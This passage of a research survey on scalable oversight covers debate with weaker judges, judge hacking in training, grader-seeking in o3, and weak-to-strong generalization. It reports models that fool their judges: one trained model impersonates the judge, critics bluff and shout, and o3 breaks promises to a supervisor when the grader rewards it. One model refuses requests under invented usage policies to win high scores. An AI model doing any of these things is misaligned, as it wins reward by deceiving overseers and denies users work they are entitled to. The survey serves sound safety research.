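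Comparing debate with letting the judge answer alone is a harder test. Debate led to more accurate answers when a text was hidden from the judge, except with the weakest judge. With nothing hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the small open-weight model Gemma 7B less accurate. It also lowered accuracy when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself.

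Kenton and colleagues also tested AI systems that defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. Judges were about as likely to believe a lone consultant when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. When an opponent argued the other side, judges noticed many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Rewards from consultancy could therefore reinforce a model's existing mistakes. Debate would reduce that risk, but it would also reward fewer correct answers.

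Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found less benefit from debate. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Weak judges who read a debate between the two models chose correctly 49.2% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Judges who read a separate explanation from each model chose correctly 57.0% of the time. The best method, at 62.1%, let the models look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers.

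This last method hardly uses the judge. When the models agreed, one of the weak judges accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the result depends on whether the stronger models agree on the correct answer. Always trusting the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, which an overseer often can't assume.

### Adding a critic

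*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a form of debate in which nobody has to defend an assigned position. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. Each then makes two speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. The critic can win by agreeing with a correct answer. In the consultancy condition, the proposer acts as a consultant and defends its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than one in which the consultant is wrong half the time.

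The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver works out a rule from examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests or an exact solution showed whether each answer was right. The judge saw the full problem and answer.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves nearly everything. The calculation treats right and wrong answers as two classes. For each class,

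F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

where c is the number of answers in that class that the judge classified correctly, and e is the judge's total number of mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. The table applies it to the pair in which Qwen3.5-122B debated and Qwen3.5-35B judged. The published error rates imply roughly these counts per 1,000 answers, of which 737 are right. The first column shows an imaginary judge that approves everything.

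| | Approves everything | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 737 | 702 | 703 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 263 | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 103 | 176 |
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

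Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points and macro-F1 by about 14. Macro-F1 rose more because almost all the improvement was in judging wrong answers, the smaller class. That is more useful for training than better judgment of right answers, because accepting wrong answers tends to do more damage than rejecting right ones.

The next table gives the results for all five pairs, with macro-F1 multiplied by 100. "Judge alone" is the judge's score when it sees only the problem and the answer. "Critic" is the critic's score if its decision to agree or disagree counted as the verdict. Both columns follow from the published error rates. The last column compares debate with consultancy.

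| Debater | Judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66 | 86 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 74 | 90 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62 | 74 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 79 | 73 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
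| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 73 | 74 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. The experiment was too small to rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points in those two.

The gains from debate do not seem to come from giving the judge more text to read. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

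### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

The table fits the first requirement. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge alone. In the other two, it scored about the same or lower. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, including those whose debates did not help, so the results do not fit the simpler explanation that debate works because checking is easier.

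To test the second requirement, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking itself. When the verdict was correct, judges in the three successful pairs had usually checked the answer, whether or not there was a critic. In the gpt-oss pair, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. In the smaller Qwen pair, it fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified these labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates.

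One programming problem gives an example of useful checking. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program also accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of 3, a case neither debater had run, and found the error.

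The gpt-oss judge dismissed a similar warning. The critic had correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which was false, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

These examples make the second requirement plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after seeing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge that simply copied the critic would have done about as well. In the other two pairs, the critic had almost nothing to add, so checking its claims better might not have helped either. To separate the two requirements, researchers would need a pair with a good critic and a judge that doesn't check, or critics that sometimes mislead on purpose. Checking matters most with misleading critics, because a judge that copies them would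 repeat their false claims.

The rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening assessment. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94–99% of the time. With the proposers' answers already saved, the short version cost about $21 for the larger Qwen pair and $91 for the Claude pair, compared with $58 and $184 for full debates.

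The theorems about debate, by contrast, rely for much of their strength on long exchanges that narrow a dispute step by step. A single failing input can show that a program is wrong, so these tasks may not need them. Rebuttals could still matter for arguments that take many steps to check, or when the debaters are being trained, which this experiment did not test.

### How firm the result is

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. The judge originally had instructions to distrust the proposer's defense and work through an example independently. Elasky and colleagues removed these and related instructions for the larger Qwen pair, and tried the stronger Qwen3.5-122B as the judge. The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100, with gains calculated before rounding.

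| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scored about the same throughout, while consultancy's scores rose. Nearly half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that made the judge worse at evaluating an answer without a critic, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the better estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there might also shrink. Simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, however, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a format the software couldn't read.

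Telling a judge to look for errors can also make it invent them. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked. The Qwen judge overruled them because of a supposed bug that a line in the program already prevented.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs cannot establish a general law. A measure unrelated to whether debate helped would still have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. They also considered two other measures, the judge's general ability and the difference between checking and solving. If all three were irrelevant and independent, the chance that at least one would separate the pairs perfectly would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Despite that figure, the critic's advantage is a more convincing explanation than an arbitrary measure would be, because there is an obvious reason for it to matter. But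 both puzzle pairs benefited and only one of the three programming pairs did, so the type of task may also have contributed.

The result also depends on reliable answer keys. In the researchers' earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a widely used programming benchmark, judges accepted 90% of the programs labeled wrong after a debate, against 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. If a test fails a sound program, a judge that correctly approves the program is marked wrong. The AI models they used to review the benchmark flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

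### Wider gaps in ability

A wider gap gives a critic more room to help, but it could also leave the judge unable to follow the argument. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the success of oversight changes with the gap. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

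p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They had models of different strengths play debate and three other games in which one model tries to outwit an overseer. From the results, they gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game, and estimated how those ratings changed with general ability.

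In debate, the overseer is the judge. Stronger models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions, while stronger debaters were no better at winning. Encouragingly, this suggests that more capable debaters won't necessarily overwhelm the judge. But Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each set, and they told the debaters to argue for assigned answers without training them to persuade.

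They estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the gap in general ability is 400 points, while a judge choosing at random would succeed 50% of the time. Their estimates for the other games are between 9% and 14%, but random play almost never wins those, so this does not show that debate works several times better. The 51.7% figure is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

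Developers might oversee a much stronger model in smaller steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Every step has to work, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success to get the probability that the whole chain works.

Whether this helps depends on how much the game favors the overseer. In an invented example using their formula, the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, and between equally capable models the overseer has a 400-point advantage. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then:

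| Number of steps | Chance per step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four steps has the highest success rate. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single step would be best, and it would succeed only about 1% of the time. A chain therefore works only if the overseer already has an advantage over a similarly capable opponent, and even then it can fail most of the time.

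The calculation treats the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues note that real steps may not be. It also assumes that once an overseer has won against a model, that model is fit to oversee the next one. But a judge can pick the right side of a debate without learning whether either debater would be honest as a judge.

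## Training models against a weaker judge

In the experiments with weaker judges, the AI debaters had instructions to persuade but no training on the judge's verdicts. Training changes the answers a judge sees, and it may also change what the model is trying to do. A model can earn a high reward by doing what its developers want, or by working out what its grader (the program or model that scores it) will reward. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

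Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader over the user. The documents have to state both preferences, because a helpful model that knew only the grader's might assume that users shared it.

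Højmark and colleagues ran this test on four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of the model from each stage to cover three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, in both directions. On average across 14 coding tests, models from later stages favored the grader more, while preferences among the other three changed much less.

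o3's honesty also came to depend more on what the grader was said to reward. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, a late stage of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early stage of o3, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

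This evidence comes from one training run, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was smaller and less certain. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's help to repeat the experiment, because it requires the intermediate stages of o3. But the method also gave sensible results on open-weight models. After Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points to 86.

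### What tests on fixed answers miss

Training a model to satisfy a judge also reinforces the judge's mistakes. Developers can look for those mistakes beforehand by testing the judge on a fixed set of answers, but training then produces different answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own judgments of its answers to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the reward came from the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's pass rate did not inflate.

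The same experiment with larger models shows that an initial test of a judge can mislead. Before training, a judge with 8 billion parameters was the strictest of three, accepting 44% of wrong answers. After one round of training, the judge itself was unchanged but accepted 93% of the trained model's wrong answers, the highest rate of the three.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain part of this. Their judges could compare each answer with the correct one, yet some still accepted empty responses such as a single bracket. Training can reinforce such a trick only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a trick's "exposure":

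exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers that use the trick, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. If N is 256, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and works 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick that appears in only 0.5% of answers but works 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times, so the model will probably exploit the less reliable trick first.

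Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A judge's accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges used to train the same starting models, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one.

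The models exploited the judge only on hard problems, which are also where people most need help with judging. The training algorithm helps explain this pattern, because it scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer scores about 2.5, but if it accepts seven, each of those scores only about 0.35. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

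Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks through earlier training, because the original model used them in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. In runs without planted tricks, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The study is good evidence about which weakness a model will exploit first, but it does not show how often models would exploit weaknesses without that earlier training.

### Adding a critic to training

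At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent could stop a model from exploiting its judge. They used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, and kept half of them out of training. The model in training was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. Each debate had four steps:

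1. Alice, the model in training, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in Alice's favor, and Bob's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favor Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

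Both rewards adjust the shared model. The baseline, ordinary RLAIF, leaves out Bob. A third version, the ceiling, rewards Alice for matching the answer key. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

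MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In the invented example, policy B was worse than policy A but earned a higher reward. The judge's MCC is 0.77 on A's answers and 0.34 on B's, so it would fall as training moved toward B. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

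In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these habits, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy leveled off near its peak.

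At its peak, debate scored about two percentage points higher than the baseline on the held-out problems, a PGR of 45%. The exact PGR is uncertain, partly because the ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

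The judge's stability matters more than the two-point difference. Kenton and colleagues needed the answer key to find each method's peak. A developer without one would see the baseline's reward rising and have no reason to stop training, even as the answers got worse. Under debate, stopping too late would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

Slower training may account for some of this stability. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how quickly a slower baseline would have started to exploit the judge. But slow learning is unlikely to explain all of it. When the researchers matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other, both seemed to have stopped improving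 about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy did not collapse afterwards.

The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, or told both players to mislead the judge. Training overrode the instructions, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. As they acknowledge, this is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that had only been prompted to.

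### Keeping the critic from exploiting the judge

The critic, Bob, can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, and Bob won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They now think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

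Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess solved this problem, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limit also makes it harder for Bob to explain a subtle error. A limit that suits contest mathematics might be far too short for explaining a flaw in a large program, where the critic may first have to describe how several parts interact.

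Some of Bob's critiques pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but even with the limit, others quibbled over the wording of the problem or used bold type and capitals to demand a rejection. Kenton and colleagues accept this to a degree, because they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first solution. They compare Bob to a defense attorney whose job is to make the strongest case, whatever the truth. On this view, debate succeeds if Alice's solutions improve, even when Bob lies. But a judge that responds to capital letters may also miss a serious objection that Bob states plainly.

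A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, was less encouraging. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind think the choice of problems was partly responsible. The model could already solve most of them, and they were also easy to judge. The DeepMind team believes this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (short fragments of text), which made it artificially weak. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models, and adjusted all of the models' parameters.

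Those differences may matter, but Kenton and colleagues' early runs also produced a critic that exploited the judge, even with harder problems and stronger models. The word limits may therefore explain more of the contrast. Running both sets of problems with and without a word limit would test this directly.

A model's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, for the same reason that training can tolerate random errors. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, the judge is correct only 42% of the time. But a right answer is three times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded, so training still favors right answers.

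A rebuttal can help when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed more, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, and Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals added no measurable benefit in their debates.

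Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and concluded that training the critic, Bob, alongside Alice was essential. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating several responses and keeping the best. There, a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic as well added little. This matters for researchers with small budgets because a frozen critic is cheaper and simpler to run.

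In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob using the answer key. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to shift. Making the critic better at telling right from wrong might therefore not help much unless the judge can make better use of its criticism.

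### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Their test cannot show whether the capability gap causes this or the judge's worse verdicts do, because weakening a judge changes both. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by training two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of different sizes. The models trained on GSM8K, and the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts without reasoning first or seeing the correct answer.

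The table shows results for the smaller model, which got 33% of held-out problems right before training. The second column gives each judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy after 150 steps |
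|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

No judge improved the smaller model's accuracy by more than about 3 points at any stage. This does not prove that weak judging was the cause, because training the same model on true answers brought no clear gain either. The evidence for this is stronger with the larger model, because training on true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge produced a detectable gain.

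The solutions that fooled the judge were mostly fluent but contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer.

Judges with a higher AUC tended to be hacked less deeply in the end, with a correlation of −0.69 across all 12 combinations. One comparison also counts against the idea that a larger capability gap between model and judge slows hacking. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had a larger gap to its 3-billion-parameter judge than the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to its 7-billion-parameter judge, yet it reached Wang's threshold in about 26 steps, while the larger model took about 90.

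With only 12 combinations, though, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the model. The study therefore provides little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the model is clearly more capable than its judge.

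Wang's finding that a judge's initial quality matters seems to conflict with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who found that accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to how a judge performs in training. The two studies may differ because the models exploited different kinds of error. Wang's models exploited ordinary wrong solutions, which were already common in the initial test, while Lyu and colleagues' models exploited empty or formulaic responses, which such a test would hardly contain. A test on fixed answers is more useful when it includes the kinds of mistakes that training will encourage, but developers may not know in advance what those are.

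Wang's experiment used small open-weight models and needed no access to a frontier lab's unreleased models. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

### Tasks without an answer key

The DeepMind team is most interested in tasks that no program can fully check, such as open-ended research or writing code that others can maintain. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to such tasks. They expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognize when there is no definite answer. But their mathematics experiment may have put debate at a disadvantage because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. After seeing a flaw in Alice's reasoning, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself. On tasks where sound reasoning is part of the goal, pointing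 out the flaw could be enough.

Reward hacking itself does carry over. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on open-ended tasks with a judge that scores answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family graded the same answers. The stronger judge's scores rose and then fell, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so it was affordable only for occasional checks. It served as a substitute for ground truth, and Kenton and colleagues suggest a similar substitute for future debate experiments.

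A stronger judge can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then used the smaller judges to train other models to follow general instructions. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the training reward rose as gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, which is the familiar pattern. When the smaller judges reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models became very high.

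When the researchers read the answers, they found that this apparent success came from a trick. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and declare the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where the Llama model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence of quality if both can be fooled in the same way. The experiment also took a lot of computing power. A full run with a reasoning judge used 64 high-end processors for about 120 hours, or some 7,700 processor-hours.

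The criteria can also be incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges that scored answers against the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without the list preferred the original model. A critic limited to arguing about whether an answer meets the criteria would not correct this, because the faults lie outside them.

In the DeepMind experiments, rewards from the answer key rose much more on training problems than on new ones, while rewards from the judge rose by more similar amounts on both. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. They tested this only within mathematics. If the pattern holds more widely, a model could learn a trick on a few exploitable tasks and use it on many others. A trial of debate on open-ended tasks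 would therefore need scores from a stronger judge, and people to read samples from successive stages of training.

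## Training strong models on weak supervision

Developers can have a weak supervisor label a fixed set of examples in advance, then train a strong model to reproduce the labels. This is simpler than training the model against a live judge, where it can keep searching until it finds answers the judge wrongly accepts. With fixed labels, the model gets no reward for finding new ways to fool the supervisor, though it may still learn the supervisor's mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the strong model ends up better at the task than its supervisor.

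Burns and colleagues demonstrated this at OpenAI in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers to make it a passable teacher, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers and used its performance as the ceiling for the PGR. The largest model's initial training used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest model's.

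On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. The students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. Reward models make this prediction in RLHF, so Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

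### Why a student can beat its teacher

The student has already learned a great deal from its initial training. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels only have to indicate which of the things the student has learned is the one people want, without conveying the knowledge itself.

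The teacher's errors do more harm when the student can easily find a pattern in them. Suppose a teacher answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If its errors are random, nothing in a question predicts them, and the rule that best fits the labels is the correct one. But if the teacher gets every question containing the word "not" wrong, and those are a quarter of the total, the student can learn to reverse its answer whenever it sees that word. It will then score 75%, the same as the teacher, and its PGR will be zero.

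The student models in Burns and colleagues' study did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if the two share errors. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorize them.

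One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The same reward made results slightly worse for small students, and none of the remedies that Burns and colleagues tried worked in every setting.

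Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this explanation for simple two-layer networks. In their setup, an input is a list of d numbers, and each task depends on one direction in that space. Initial training has narrowed the strong model's search to an s-dimensional region that contains the right direction. By training on a weak specialist's outputs, the strong model then learns this direction in roughly s^(3/2) steps, however large d is. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For one kind of task covered by the theory, the weak model would have needed on the order of 10 billion examples to learn the same thing.

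Under the theorem's conditions, the strong student also keeps its other abilities, whereas ordinary training on the true reward for the same task can destroy its abilities on similar tasks. But the proof assumes that the teacher is already accurate on the task, and it guarantees only that the student will be about as accurate as the teacher. The theorem therefore explains how weak labels can draw out knowledge the student partly has, but it does not show that a student can correct a poor teacher.

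Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, address the teacher's errors directly, for students simple enough to analyze exactly. For one such kind of student,

student's error = E₀ + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

where E₀ is the error the student would make with perfect labels. Imagine a student that can only fit straight lines. If the teacher's answers zigzag around the true line, the student averages the zigzags away. If the teacher's line is slightly too steep, the student copies the mistake in full. A teacher with an error of 5, of which the student can represent 1, therefore produces a better student than a teacher with an error of 3, of which the student can represent 2.5.

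The most accurate teacher may thus be the wrong choice. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabeled data can always settle which teacher is best, but that a small set of correct labels can. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many teachers there are and how they differ, not on how complex the student is. Their results do not cover the way developers normally train neural networks, where the student's response to a mixture of labels is not a simple mixture of its responses to each.

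### Choosing which labels to trust

Developers could also discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network that takes the teacher's activations as it finishes an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They trained this network on one multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, then applied it to the teacher's answers on five others. They trained the student only on the highest-scoring answers.

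The table shows the average results for a 13-billion-parameter student whose teacher, with 1 billion parameters, was right 43.1% of the time.

| Labels used to train the student | Student's accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% |
| Teacher's labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 12% |
| Teacher's labels, chosen by the filter | 80.9% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% |

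The filter made the most difference in this pair. In the other seven pairs, labels chosen at random already achieved 48–91% of the possible gain, and filtered labels achieved 93–114%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure the gain relative to the student's score before training. Burns and colleagues' PGR measures it relative to the teacher's score, so the student in the table would have a PGR of 81% before any training. Training on random labels would raise this only to 83%. A high PGR may therefore reflect what the student could already do more than what the training method added.

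On chess puzzles, some students did better when trained on filtered labels from a weak teacher than on the same number of correct labels. One student scored 44.1% with filtered labels and 39.9% with correct ones, although its teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. Most of the advantage came from the filter's selection of puzzles, since replacing the teacher's labels with the official answers to the same puzzles only lowered the score to 43.6%. Using each trained student as the teacher of a larger one raised the final score to 48.2%. But in another family of models, the largest student reached only 41.5%, compared with 54.5% when trained on correct labels.

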